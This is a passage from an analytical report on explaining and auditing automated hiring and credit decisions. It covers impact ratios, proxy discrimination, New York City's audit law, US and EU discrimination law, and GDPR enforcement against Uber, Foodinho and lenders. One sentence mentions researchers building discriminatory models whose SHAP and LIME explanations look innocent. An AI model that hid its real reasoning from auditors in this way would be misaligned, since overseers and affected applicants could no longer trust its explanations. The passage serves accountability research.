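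An employer has much better grounds for giving a candidate the model's reason if it has tested that reason. Suppose a model rejects a candidate and cites her lack of SQL experience. The employer reruns her application 50 times and gets two invitations. When it adds a line about SQL and repeats the reruns, it gets 45, while changes to her name, age and college make almost no difference. The employer can then tell her that SQL experience would very probably have got her an interview, which is close to the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested for profiling. The evidence for that statement is the reruns, since the model's text only indicated what to test.

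Random variation is harder to accommodate. If the same application gets an invitation in 20 out of 50 runs, a candidate rejected on the only run that counted was rejected partly by chance. To be accurate, the employer would have to say so in the rejection letter, and it is difficult to see what principle the employer applied to her but not to an identical candidate who was invited. The employer could decide by majority over many runs, which would make the result more stable, but it would still have to find the reason for that result.

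An employer that uses a fixed rule can state the principle and the facts it recorded, and the only uncertain step is whether the model read the résumé correctly. This works for qualifications and income limits, but less well for the quality of a writing sample or the promise of an unusual career. Employers may want a language model to judge these because no one has managed to write a rule for them.

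## Statistical audits for bias

An employer could check the reason in every rejection letter, find them all true and still not notice that its software rejects one group far more often than another, because the difference shows up only in the totals for each group.

### A gap that no letter mentions

Suppose a lender's software handles 1,000 applications from each of two groups and approves 600 in the first and 420 in the second. The impact ratio is a group's approval rate divided by that of the most favoured group:

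impact ratio = 42% ÷ 60% = 0.70

The gap of 18 percentage points is too large to be plausibly explained by chance, since random variation in groups of this size would typically produce a gap of about two points.

Each of the 580 refused people in the second group can receive a true reason that never mentions their group. The table shows how this can happen if approval depends partly on payment records.

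| Payment record | First group: approved | Second group: approved | Approval rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 560 of 800 | 308 of 440 | 70% |
| Poor | 40 of 200 | 112 of 560 | 20% |
| Total | 600 of 1,000 | 420 of 1,000 | |

The gap arises entirely because the second group has a larger share of poor records. The lender's software has no input for group membership, so if a refused applicant asked what would have happened had she belonged to the first group, the lender could truthfully answer that nothing would have changed. In Huang and Grote's example, by contrast, a single counterfactual could show Kenji, the rejected candidate, that his race had affected the decision.

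### Proxies

The payment record may still be a proxy, an input that carries information about a trait the software never receives. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) gives an example. Payday lenders, who make small, expensive short-term loans, don't usually report repaid loans, but unpaid ones often appear in credit files. People with little access to banks, who tend to come from minority communities, can therefore damage their record by failing to repay such a loan but can't improve it by repaying one.

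The choice of what to predict can also disadvantage a group. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) gives the example of an employer that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are late more often because they are poorer on average and live further from work, the software will rate them lower even if they do the job better. The report also describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s based on its past admissions decisions. The program discriminated against women and immigrants, as the school's staff had done.

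*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that Illinois has banned employers from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups in AI-driven decisions. But almost every useful input is related to some protected trait, so banning one proxy leaves others. An auditor therefore has to ask how much each input improves the predictions and whether an alternative would predict as well with a smaller gap between groups.

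### The four-fifths rule

US enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The lender's ratio of 0.70 would fail this test. But *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that the federal employment regulator calls the four-fifths threshold "merely a rule of thumb".

The four-fifths rule is unreliable with small numbers. If a firm selects six of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio is 0.67, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.83, above the 0.8 threshold. The rule can also miss large gaps in refusal rates when a lender approves most people. Approval rates of 95% and 80% give a ratio of 0.84, which passes, although people in the second group are four times as likely to be refused. The ratio alone therefore can't establish whether a firm has discriminated.

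### What an audit needs

A loan officer might notice that she keeps turning down people from one part of town. If software decides alone, the lender has to keep records that would let an auditor find the same pattern. The records should cover every application, including those an early filter removed, and show the inputs, score, cut-off, model version and any later correction.

The auditor should also compare errors. Suppose it were possible to know who would have repaid.

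| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 700 | 600 |
| Approved applicants who repay | 560 of 600 | 390 of 420 |
| Default rate among approved applicants | 6.7% | 7.1% |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 140 of 700 (20%) | 210 of 600 (35%) |

The lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it sees only the default rates, which are almost equal. To estimate the last row, it could approve a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off or find out how refused applicants repaid other lenders. An auditor also has to decide which measure matters most. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) cites proofs that a model generally can't equalise approval rates, error rates and the meaning of a score when the groups' underlying repayment rates differ.

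All these comparisons require knowing who belongs to which group. US mortgage lenders must collect and report this information, but other lenders generally may not ask applicants about race or sex. They can estimate race from surnames and addresses:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

If a surname is equally common in both groups, but members of the second group are four times as likely to live in the applicant's area, she has an 80% chance of belonging to the second group. Guessing applicants' groups this way can hide bias. If the lender misclassified a random 20% of each group, the measured approval rates would be 56.4% and 45.6%, and the ratio would rise from 0.70 to 0.81, enough to pass the four-fifths test.

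In the EU, the GDPR's limits on sensitive data cover ethnic origin but not sex or age. The AI Act created an exception for builders of high-risk systems who strictly need sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Firms also have a self-interested reason not to collect group data, since a record of a gap between groups could help someone sue them.

Once an auditor has found a gap, the lender can look for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that predicts as well but produces a smaller gap. Retraining the model 100 times may produce one. Suppose an equally accurate version approves 565 people in the first group and 455 in the second. This raises the ratio to 0.81 and keeps the total at 1,020 loans, so it costs the lender almost nothing if no more of them default. The lender should check the result on new applicants, since the best of 100 models may have done well partly by luck.

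### The Apple Card review

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Customer service could not explain the difference. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York. It used regression, a statistical method that compares people who are alike in other respects. In simplified form:

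outcome = a + b × woman + c × credit score + d × income + …

The number b is the remaining difference between women and men with the same credit score, income and so on. The department concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no intentional discrimination or unlawful disparate impact.

The method is good at detecting whether a lender treats similar people differently, but it is less suited to finding proxies. A regression that included the payment record from the table above would show no gap, although the impact ratio is 0.70. The department's report gives no regression results, list of controls or approval rates by sex, so outsiders cannot judge how large the overall gap was. The report does acknowledge that lawful factors such as income and credit history often reflect past discrimination.

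The bank could name the factors behind its decision on each person who had complained to the department. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit records, for instance because only one was named on the mortgage. The couples would have had their answer much sooner with these explanations, but federal law requires a lender to explain a refusal, not a low limit. Finding out whether the decisions were biased against women in general took data on hundreds of thousands of other people, which the individual explanations could not replace.

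### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has let employers use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results by sex and race and notify candidates that the tool is being used. The law sets no pass mark, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool that selects one group at half the rate of another.

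The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software may therefore have different duties, depending on how they describe their recruiters' role. As with the GDPR, a firm can avoid the rules by overstating people's role in its decisions.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a keen job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, since some may not use such tools and others may have decided that the law does not cover the tools they use. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

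Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. However, auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths test. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. They had a reason to withhold it, because publishing a bad ratio can lead to lawsuits, while the fine for breaking the law is at most $1,500 per violation per day.

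Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. Their collection was larger and later, and they counted audits, not ratios, so one low figure among twenty was enough. They also found that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. To see how much this could matter, they assumed that all x applicants with missing data belonged to a single group:

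selected ÷ (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applied + x)

Suppose a tool selects 28 of 50 applicants in a small group and 60% of those in the most favoured group, so the ratio of the two selection rates is 0.93. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. If they all belonged to the small group, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.47, if none of them were selected, to 1.30, if all of them were. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones.

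Some audits reflected little of the employer's own decisions. The law lets employers pool their data, so an employer may publish an audit that includes few or none of its own candidates. In one case, the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. For tools that give scores, the law requires a comparison of the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could have a large gap between groups at that cutoff and none at the median.

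Enforcement was weak too. The city's consumer and worker protection department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, whereas state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software, 75% never reached the department. Enforcement may now be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more staff, a new research division and an early focus on algorithmic decisions.

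Outsiders can avoid the problem of missing data by assigning the groups themselves. Karvonen and Marks did this by changing the names on résumés, and so did Roy and colleagues. Such tests isolate the effect of a name, but they can't show how an employer's real applicants fare.

### Disparate impact in US law

Disparate impact is the US legal term for a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* recounts that Regulation B had referred to it as the "effects test" since 1977. Under that test, such a practice could be illegal even if the lender did not intend to discriminate, unless it met a legitimate business need that less discriminatory means could not meet as well. An audit that found a large gap between groups and an equally accurate, less discriminatory alternative would have been strong evidence against the lender.

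The CFPB's removal of the test took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the agency now maintains that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover unintentional effects, and it adopted the change as proposed after about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). A US lender must still give each refused applicant specific reasons, but these two agencies will no longer act on a pattern of refusals without evidence of intent to discriminate.

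Courts may disagree with the CFPB's reading of the act. On 29 October, the National Urban League (a civil rights group) and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit challenging the rule, in federal court (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The rule does not change state laws or the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages (KPMG, 2026, *CFPB Final Rules*).

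The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's disparate-impact rule, which it argues pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). This objection would be strong against a lender that added points to the scores of applicants of one race, but it is weaker against a lender that chooses between equally accurate models before anyone applies and then uses the same formula for everyone.

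Some states have tightened their rules on hiring. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whatever the intention. Cunningham and Witt report that Connecticut's new law, which applies from October 2027, requires no audits but lets courts consider an employer's anti-bias testing. Connecticut legislators dropped an earlier plan to make employers state the core reasons for an adverse decision.

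### Indirect discrimination in EU law

Under EU law, a neutral criterion that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the firm can show that the criterion is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. EU law sets no four-fifths threshold. EU directives cover race and sex both at work and in access to services such as credit, but they cover religion, disability, age and sexual orientation only at work. National laws may go further.

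The Court of Justice has long recognised that opaque systems make discrimination hard to prove. Its *Danfoss* ruling of 1989 concerned a pay system that employees could not understand. The court held that if women in a fairly large group earned less on average than men, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. The same reasoning could apply to an unexplained scoring model, but a rejected candidate would first need the average results for men and women. In *Meister* (2012), the court held that a rejected candidate had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, but added that a refusal to disclose anything could count against the employer.

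From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will require builders of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible bias, but unlike New York's law, it won't require them to publish results by group. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that most discrimination laws protect only listed traits, so they don't apply if software disadvantages a group it has created, such as people who shop late at night, unless that group overlaps with a protected one.

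### When one group gets worse explanations

Explanations can themselves be unequal. Popoola and Sheppard propose that people who are alike in every relevant respect should be equally likely to receive a given explanation, whichever group they belong to:

P(explanation | relevant facts, group a) = P(explanation | relevant facts, group b)

In one example, a lender approves two applicants who differ only in their group, but its model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more for income. An audit of approvals would miss this difference because both applicants got the loan.

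The accuracy of explanations can also differ between groups. LIME's copy of a model may be worse for groups with few examples in the data. Popoola and Sheppard cite research that found lower-quality explanations for minorities. Suppose the lender checks its refusal letters by correcting the stated fact and rerunning each application. If the check confirms the reason in 95% of the first group's 400 letters and 80% of the second group's 580, then 20 people in the first group and 116 in the second received a wrong reason.

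Letters that are equally accurate for two groups may still be less useful to one of them if its members find the suggested change harder to make or the letter harder to understand. Popoola and Sheppard include both concerns among their five principles for fair explanations. They note that no existing measure captures whether groups can understand and use explanations equally well, so their proposed audit ends with tests on people.

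They also argue that explanations computed after the decision can never prove that a model's reasoning is fair. Researchers have built discriminatory models whose SHAP and LIME results look innocent, so auditors should not accept such results as proof. A firm can get better evidence by changing the inputs to its own model and observing the results. This test shows what the model does with a given debt, but not how much discrimination contributed to that debt. Estimating that contribution requires assumptions about causes.

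### Audits instead of explanations

The critics who would assess whole systems instead of explaining single decisions are right about group bias, because dividing one number by another revealed what the 580 accurate letters could not.

An audit is just as poor at finding individual mistakes. If wrong data caused 30 refusals in each group, correcting them all would raise the impact ratio only from 0.70 to 0.71. None of the published New York audits covered in *Null Compliance* contained enough explanation to help a job seeker decide whether to apply.

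Huang and Grote objected that checks on a whole system give the refused person no way to act on her own behalf. If the lender switches to the model that approves 455 people in the second group, future applicants benefit, but the 580 people already refused remain refused. This is a good objection to audits as firms now conduct them, but a lender with complete records could run the 580 old applications through the new model and write to everyone who passes, and a regulator could require this.

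Explanations can also improve the audit. If "length of residence" appears in 40% of the second group's refusal letters and 15% of the first group's, the auditor knows which input to examine first, provided the letters give the real reasons.

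## Enforcement cases: what regulators and courts found in deployed systems

An auditor can usually work only with the records a firm hands over. Regulators and courts can demand more, and they can rule against a firm that cannot produce any. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026), a survey of national rulings, reports that the most heavily litigated automated decisions in Europe are made by ride-hailing and delivery platforms. Fewer cases concern credit.

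### The Uber fine

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored how drivers behaved on the road and how passengers rated them. It suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, such as taking a detour to raise the fare or accepting a trip without intending to complete it, and drivers could not earn through Uber without an account. Low ratings could also lead to suspension, and persistently low ratings to permanent removal.

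On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), announced a fine of 824,990,000 euros against Uber. According to the summary in EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber breached Article 22 of the GDPR by taking prohibited, solely automated decisions, and Article 13 by telling drivers too little about them. The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case with the AP, refers in its notice *Automated decisions* (2026) to the "complete absence of human intervention" in the suspensions.

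The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the CNIL on behalf of 171 drivers. It added to the complaint in 2021. The AP led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The same complaint had already led to two other fines. One, of 290 million euros in 2024, was for sending drivers' data outside the EU. The other, of 10 million euros in December 2023, was for failing to inform drivers properly. In that decision, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2023) found that the form for requesting one's data took too many steps to reach in the app, and that the wording of the steps did not lead drivers to it. Uber objected that no law or guideline says how many steps are allowed, but drivers who can't find the form will have trouble asking why the software suspended them.

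Uber has appealed against the 2026 fine, and no court had given a final ruling by early October. In Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent removal. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because few drivers were affected, and said it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

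That number covers one year out of five and leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, points out that the AP has not published its own count, so the scale of the practice remains unknown. Under the GDPR, authorities must consider the number of people affected, among other factors, so this argument may help Uber if the total turns out to be small. But the maximum fine depends on turnover, and Rijo puts Uber's maximum at about 1.78 billion euros, a little more than twice what the AP imposed.

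The argument about brief suspensions has some support in earlier case law. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court treated a temporary suspension after a fraud signal as reversible, and therefore not serious enough for Article 22 to apply. The AP took the opposite view of much the same practice. The AP's view seems better, because a few days without income is serious for someone who lives on her fares, but a court could well ask how long the suspensions lasted.

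Outsiders can't check whether Uber automated permanent removals, though its logs should show if anyone opened the file before an account closed. Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* (2026), an analysis by a compliance vendor, noted that the AP had not yet published the full decision. It is also unclear from the announcement whether Uber invoked an exception to Article 22, such as necessity for a contract. Uber points out that drivers can dispute a suspension, but as Kaamel observes, a later appeal does not change how the firm made the original decision.

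The AP reports that Uber has stopped the practice. The drivers get none of the fine. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

### Two reviewers in Kraków

In the 2026 case, the AP found no human involvement. Uber's earlier dispute with four drivers in the Amsterdam courts was about whether the people who took part in the decisions affected the outcome.

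In 2020, the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) took Uber to court on behalf of four drivers from London, Birmingham and Lisbon whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. ITPro's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over 'robo-firing' algorithm* reports that the drivers denied the accusations and that Uber had not gone to the police. Three drivers received messages that gave no specifics, while the fourth learned what behaviour Uber objected to.

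BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, describes how Uber decided whether to close a driver's account. Software checked drivers' behaviour against dozens of rules. Two members of a risk team in Kraków then examined each case, and Uber's internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's signal. Both had to agree before Uber closed an account, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling. The District Court accepted this as human involvement.

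On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding for three of the four drivers. It held that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The translation is from Fountain Court Chambers (2023), whose member Jacob Turner had advised the drivers' lawyer. Uber had described its protocols but not how the two employees had influenced these decisions. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples of, or figures on, cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and then decided based on the conversation.

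The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and the court thought it plausible that a person had really intervened. An interview is decent evidence that someone listened, but it doesn't show that anything the driver said could have changed the result.

The fourth driver, having lost on this point, was also denied the explanation, because the court limited the right to learn the logic to solely automated decisions. Metikoš (2023) criticises that limit in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the rulings. He argues that software can play a crucial part in decisions that people formally take, and notes that Austria's data protection authority granted a request in such a case in 2020. The fourth driver's situation supports him, because the interview gave Uber grounds not to explain the fraud software, even though the software was no less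 relevant.

The other three won a right to know which factors Uber had considered and their weight "at an aggregate level", in enough detail to understand the reasons. Uber had argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters. The judges accepted that Uber might withhold some information but ruled that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate. The CJEU took a similar position on trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* almost two years later.

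Uber responded to the ruling by describing the human review again. In October 2023 the District Court found that two of the drivers had still received nothing meaningful about the automated part of the decision. It considered the explanation to a third driver sufficient, as Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* reports. By then Uber owed penalties of 584,000 euros, or 146 days at 4,000 euros a day. The judge wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business model, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. Uber's description of its reviewers, even if true, did not explain the automated stage, which the court had already found determined the result.

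### Evidence of a real review

Other authorities have also checked whether human reviewers influence outcomes. In 2021 Portugal's regulator examined a university's plan to use software to score students' webcam footage for signs of cheating. Teachers would have made the final decision, but the university had given them no criteria for interpreting the scores. The regulator expected that they would generally confirm the software's results. Mike concludes that a reviewer needs a basis for disagreeing as well as the authority to do so.

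Spain's regulator, by contrast, found in January 2021 that Article 22 did not apply to Caixabank, because employees used customer profiles but exercised their own judgement on individual credit and pricing decisions. The regulator still fined the bank six million euros for telling customers too little about the profiles and relying on invalid consent.

None of these accounts includes the most useful figure, the share of cases in which reviewers disagreed with the software. A log of overrides would have given the court something to examine besides a protocol, though it would not have proved that the Kraków team's judgement was sound, since professionals in experiments often override good advice.

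### Ola's penalties and the value of a single ride

The Court of Appeal ruled on the same day against Ola, another ride-hailing company. When drivers asked Ola for their information, it had sent them data files. Ola's system automatically deducted money from drivers when it classed a ride as invalid. In 2021 the District Court had found these deductions significant because they affected drivers' rights under their contracts. EU Law Analysis (2021) quotes the court's order that Ola disclose "the main assessment criteria and their role" in the decision, so that drivers could check whether it was correct and lawful. On appeal, the drivers also won access to information about two more tools, a fraud probability score and an "earnings profile".

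The District Court had found complaints about which driver gets which ride less persuasive, since losing one ride has only a small, short-term effect. Mike argues more generally that failing to offer someone a particular job is not serious enough for Article 22, but a judgement about the person that lowers her standing in the system can be.

A class action against Uber will test that line. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons, covers drivers in seven countries since December 2020 and argues that automated pay and ride allocation together determine what a driver earns. The claimant's economists estimate that 48% of the Dutch drivers in their data now earn less per hour, with an average loss of 7,508 euros a year. In the British data the share is 66.7% and the average loss 5,337 pounds. These are one side's provisional figures,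 and they come from drivers who had asked for their data and may well have the most to complain about. The claim also shows another use for access requests, since combining thousands of rides from many drivers might reveal effects of a pay algorithm that one driver's records could hardly show.

### Couriers in Italy

The Italian regulator, the Garante, fined two food delivery companies in 2021 over the software that managed their riders. At one of them, Deliveroo, the software ranked riders and gave those with better rankings access to the busiest shifts. The Garante fined Deliveroo 2.5 million euros for not being open about how the software assigned orders and shifts to about 8,000 riders. It also ordered the company to check periodically that the results were correct, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. The Garante treated the ranking as an automated decision under Article 22 because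 it affected riders' earnings week after week, even though no single shift was decisive.

Foodinho, part of the Glovo group, had about 19,000 riders in Italy at the time. Its formula penalised riders who declined orders or were slow to accept them. Foodinho argued that the process was not solely automated because employees had set the parameters by hand. The Garante rejected this because nobody looked at individual riders once the system was running. If the argument had succeeded, hardly any decision would count as solely automated, because someone always chooses the settings. GRC World Forums reports that Foodinho had no procedure for riders to reach a human, give their side or contest their exclusion from work. The Garante fined Foodinho 2.6 million euros.

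On 1 October 2022 Sebastian Galassi, a Foodinho rider, died after a road accident in Florence while making a delivery. Newspapers then reported that his account had been disconnected, and the Garante opened an investigation on its own initiative (Garante Privacy, 2024). Inspectors visited the company between December 2022 and July 2023. In November 2024, three years after its previous fine, the Garante fined Foodinho again, this time five million euros for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders.

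Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) lists among the problems the standardised messages that riders received when the company blocked or deactivated their accounts. The Garante ordered Foodinho to revise these messages and to give riders a way to obtain human intervention, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. The Garante had already found the right to human intervention missing in 2021, so the first fine was evidently not enough to secure it.

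### Refused credit

Regulators fined the Berlin bank and the Hamburg finance company for failing to explain credit card refusals. Neither regulator objected to automation itself. The Berlin authority counted it in the bank's favour that it had admitted the breach and already changed its processes.

In March 2022 the Swedish regulator fined Klarna, a Swedish bank, partly because its privacy notice did not say which circumstances always led to a refusal of credit. The notice listed the types of data behind the bank's automated credit decisions, such as contact and financial details. The case did not concern any particular refusal. Mike reads the decision as requiring firms to tell people which combinations of facts will count against them, not just which facts the firm collects. That is easy enough for a lender with fixed cut-offs, but if a lender uses a complex model, there may be few circumstances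 that always lead to a refusal.

In these three cases the regulators asked whether the firm had explained its decisions. Finland's data protection ombudsman also asked whether the reason for the decision was valid. In 2019 he examined Svea Ekonomi, a lender whose software excluded applicants solely because of an age limit, and found that age describes neither a person's solvency nor their willingness to pay. The lender also had to tell applicants about the logic of the decision and its consequences. An accurate letter citing the age limit would have met that requirement, but it would not have made age a valid reason to exclude someone.

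### Which duties firms failed

The table groups the cases by type of failure. Disclosure means telling people in general that software makes the decisions and how it makes them, while explanation is about one person's result.

| Case | Disclosure | Explanation | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, fine of 2026 | Insufficient | – | None before suspension |
| Uber, appeal of 2023 | – | Insufficient for three of four drivers | Symbolic for three of four drivers |
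| Ola, appeal of 2023 | – | Insufficient | – |
| Deliveroo Italy, 2021 | Insufficient | – | – |
| Foodinho, 2021 | Insufficient | – | No way to obtain it |
| Foodinho, 2024 | Insufficient | Standardised messages | No adequate way to obtain it |
| Berlin bank, 2023 | – | Generic | – |
| Hamburg finance company, 2025 | – | Insufficient | – |
| Klarna, 2022 | Insufficient | – | – |
| Svea Ekonomi, 2019 | Insufficient | – | – |
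| Caixabank, 2021 | Insufficient | – | Sufficient |

Disclosure failures are the most common, appearing in seven of the eleven cases. They are also the easiest to prove, because a regulator only has to read the firm's privacy notice. Proving that an explanation was inadequate takes a particular person's correspondence with the firm, and proving that a review had no substance takes the firm's internal records or its failure to produce any. The count therefore reflects what is easy to detect as much as what firms do wrong.

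The explanations in these cases were missing, generic or about the wrong stage of the decision. The central issue was never a specific, plausible but false reason, which language models can easily write. This is hardly reassuring, because customers who receive such a reason have little cause to complain.

### Who complained, and how long it took

Most of the platform workers had help from an organisation. A human rights group represented the French drivers, and a union represented the British and Portuguese ones. The Berlin customer complained on his own, but his sound finances gave him reason to doubt the refusal. Someone with a patchy financial record would have been more likely to believe the refusal was justified.

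Even with that help, redress was slow. The French drivers waited six years from their complaint to the fine on Uber, and the appeal may add several more. The drivers in the Amsterdam case waited about three years for the right to an explanation, and two of them were still waiting for the explanation six months after winning that right. The Garante took just over two years to reach its second Foodinho decision. By contrast, the Platform Work Directive gives a platform two weeks to answer a worker who asks for a review.

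Drivers who win an explanation do not necessarily get their work back. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports a separate judgment that ordered Uber to reinstate drivers, but it was a default judgment, so the court never heard Uber's side.

### Cases that never arise

Nearly all these cases began with a complaint, so they can't show how common such failures are. Firms whose reviewers do their job have little reason to appear in court, so the Kraków team doesn't show that human review is usually symbolic. A regulator could get a better estimate by randomly sampling refusals from many firms and checking what happened in each.

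The systems are also old. The AP's findings end in 2022, before firms could readily hand such decisions to language models. Uber says its current process includes human review, but nobody has tested that claim in these proceedings.

The rulings also do not settle whether the software was right about the drivers. The Court of Appeal had to decide what information Uber owed them, and it could do so without determining whether they had committed fraud. Drivers have the same right to an explanation whether or not they cheated. A driver who was wrongly flagged can use the explanation to clear her name, but only if someone at Uber is willing to look at the evidence again.

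## Surveys and records: who answers for a decision

Surveys can reach firms that no customer has ever complained about, but the firms describe themselves.

### How common automated decisions are

Every two years the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) ask financial firms how they use AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covers responses from 118 firms, 50 of them UK banks. The firms said that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making and that 2% were fully autonomous.

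The 2% is a share of uses rather than decisions, so a program that sorts one team's emails counts as much as one that handles every credit card application. Large UK banks reported a median of 39 uses each. A bank with 39 uses whose software refused card applicants by itself could report that as a single use, less than 3% of its total. The survey defined AI as machines simulating human intelligence, so some firms may have left out software that only applies preset rules, like the Berlin bank's.

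The regulators published the next edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full survey, which included questions about AI agents. Of these 105, 80% had agents and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. This 2% is a share of firms, so it isn't comparable with the 2% from 2024.

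"Broad autonomy" is also a much narrower category than a solely automated decision. In the same survey, 46% of firms had agents that could carry out actions within predefined rules. An agent that refuses everyone below a cut-off would fit that description, and under the GDPR its refusals would count as made without human involvement. At most 9% of firms used agents to approve customer outcomes or planned to within a year, but that figure excludes firms that rely on an ordinary scoring model instead.

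Survey results can depend heavily on wording. CIO Dive, a trade publication, cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. The two surveys may have reached different firms, but a firm can also give its agents some autonomy and still deny that it is broad.

Berchem (2026), in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, notes that the regulators encouraged all firms to take part. The sample therefore consists of firms that chose to answer. Firms with well-organised AI governance probably found it easier to answer, and any firm writing to its own regulator has reason to emphasise human control. Lawyers cited in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* say that the FCA has detected failings at more than 200 financial companies, more than the number that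 answered the survey. The survey's figures for automation are probably too low.

### How well firms understand their systems

In the 2024 survey, 46% of firms said they only partially understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely. The Bank of England attributed the partial understanding largely to the use of systems from outside vendors. Vendors supplied a third of all AI uses but 65% of those in human resources, so a firm may know least about the software that rejects job candidates.

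In 2026, vendors supplied 53% of the systems that firms considered highly material, up from 35% two years earlier, DIGIT reports. Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the vendor's assurances, according to 凤凰网's *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026), a Chinese news report. A lender that relies on such assurances without understanding the system can pass on the vendor's reasons for a decision but can't tell whether they are true.

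Most firms with AI use explanation methods. In 2024, 72% used feature importance, which ranks inputs by their influence across all of a model's decisions, and 64% used Shapley values, the basis of SHAP. A global ranking helps a developer notice that a model relies too heavily on one input, but it is of little use to a refused applicant.

That matches the findings of *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), for which Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Most of the organisations that used explanations gave them to their own engineers to find faults in the models, not to the people affected. The interviewees were not a random sample, and they spoke before language models and the recent court rulings, but Górski's more recent account of banks points the same way. The ICO also thinks some employers automate decisions without realising it,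 and those employers are very unlikely to have prepared explanations for the candidates they reject.

### What to record when nobody will remember

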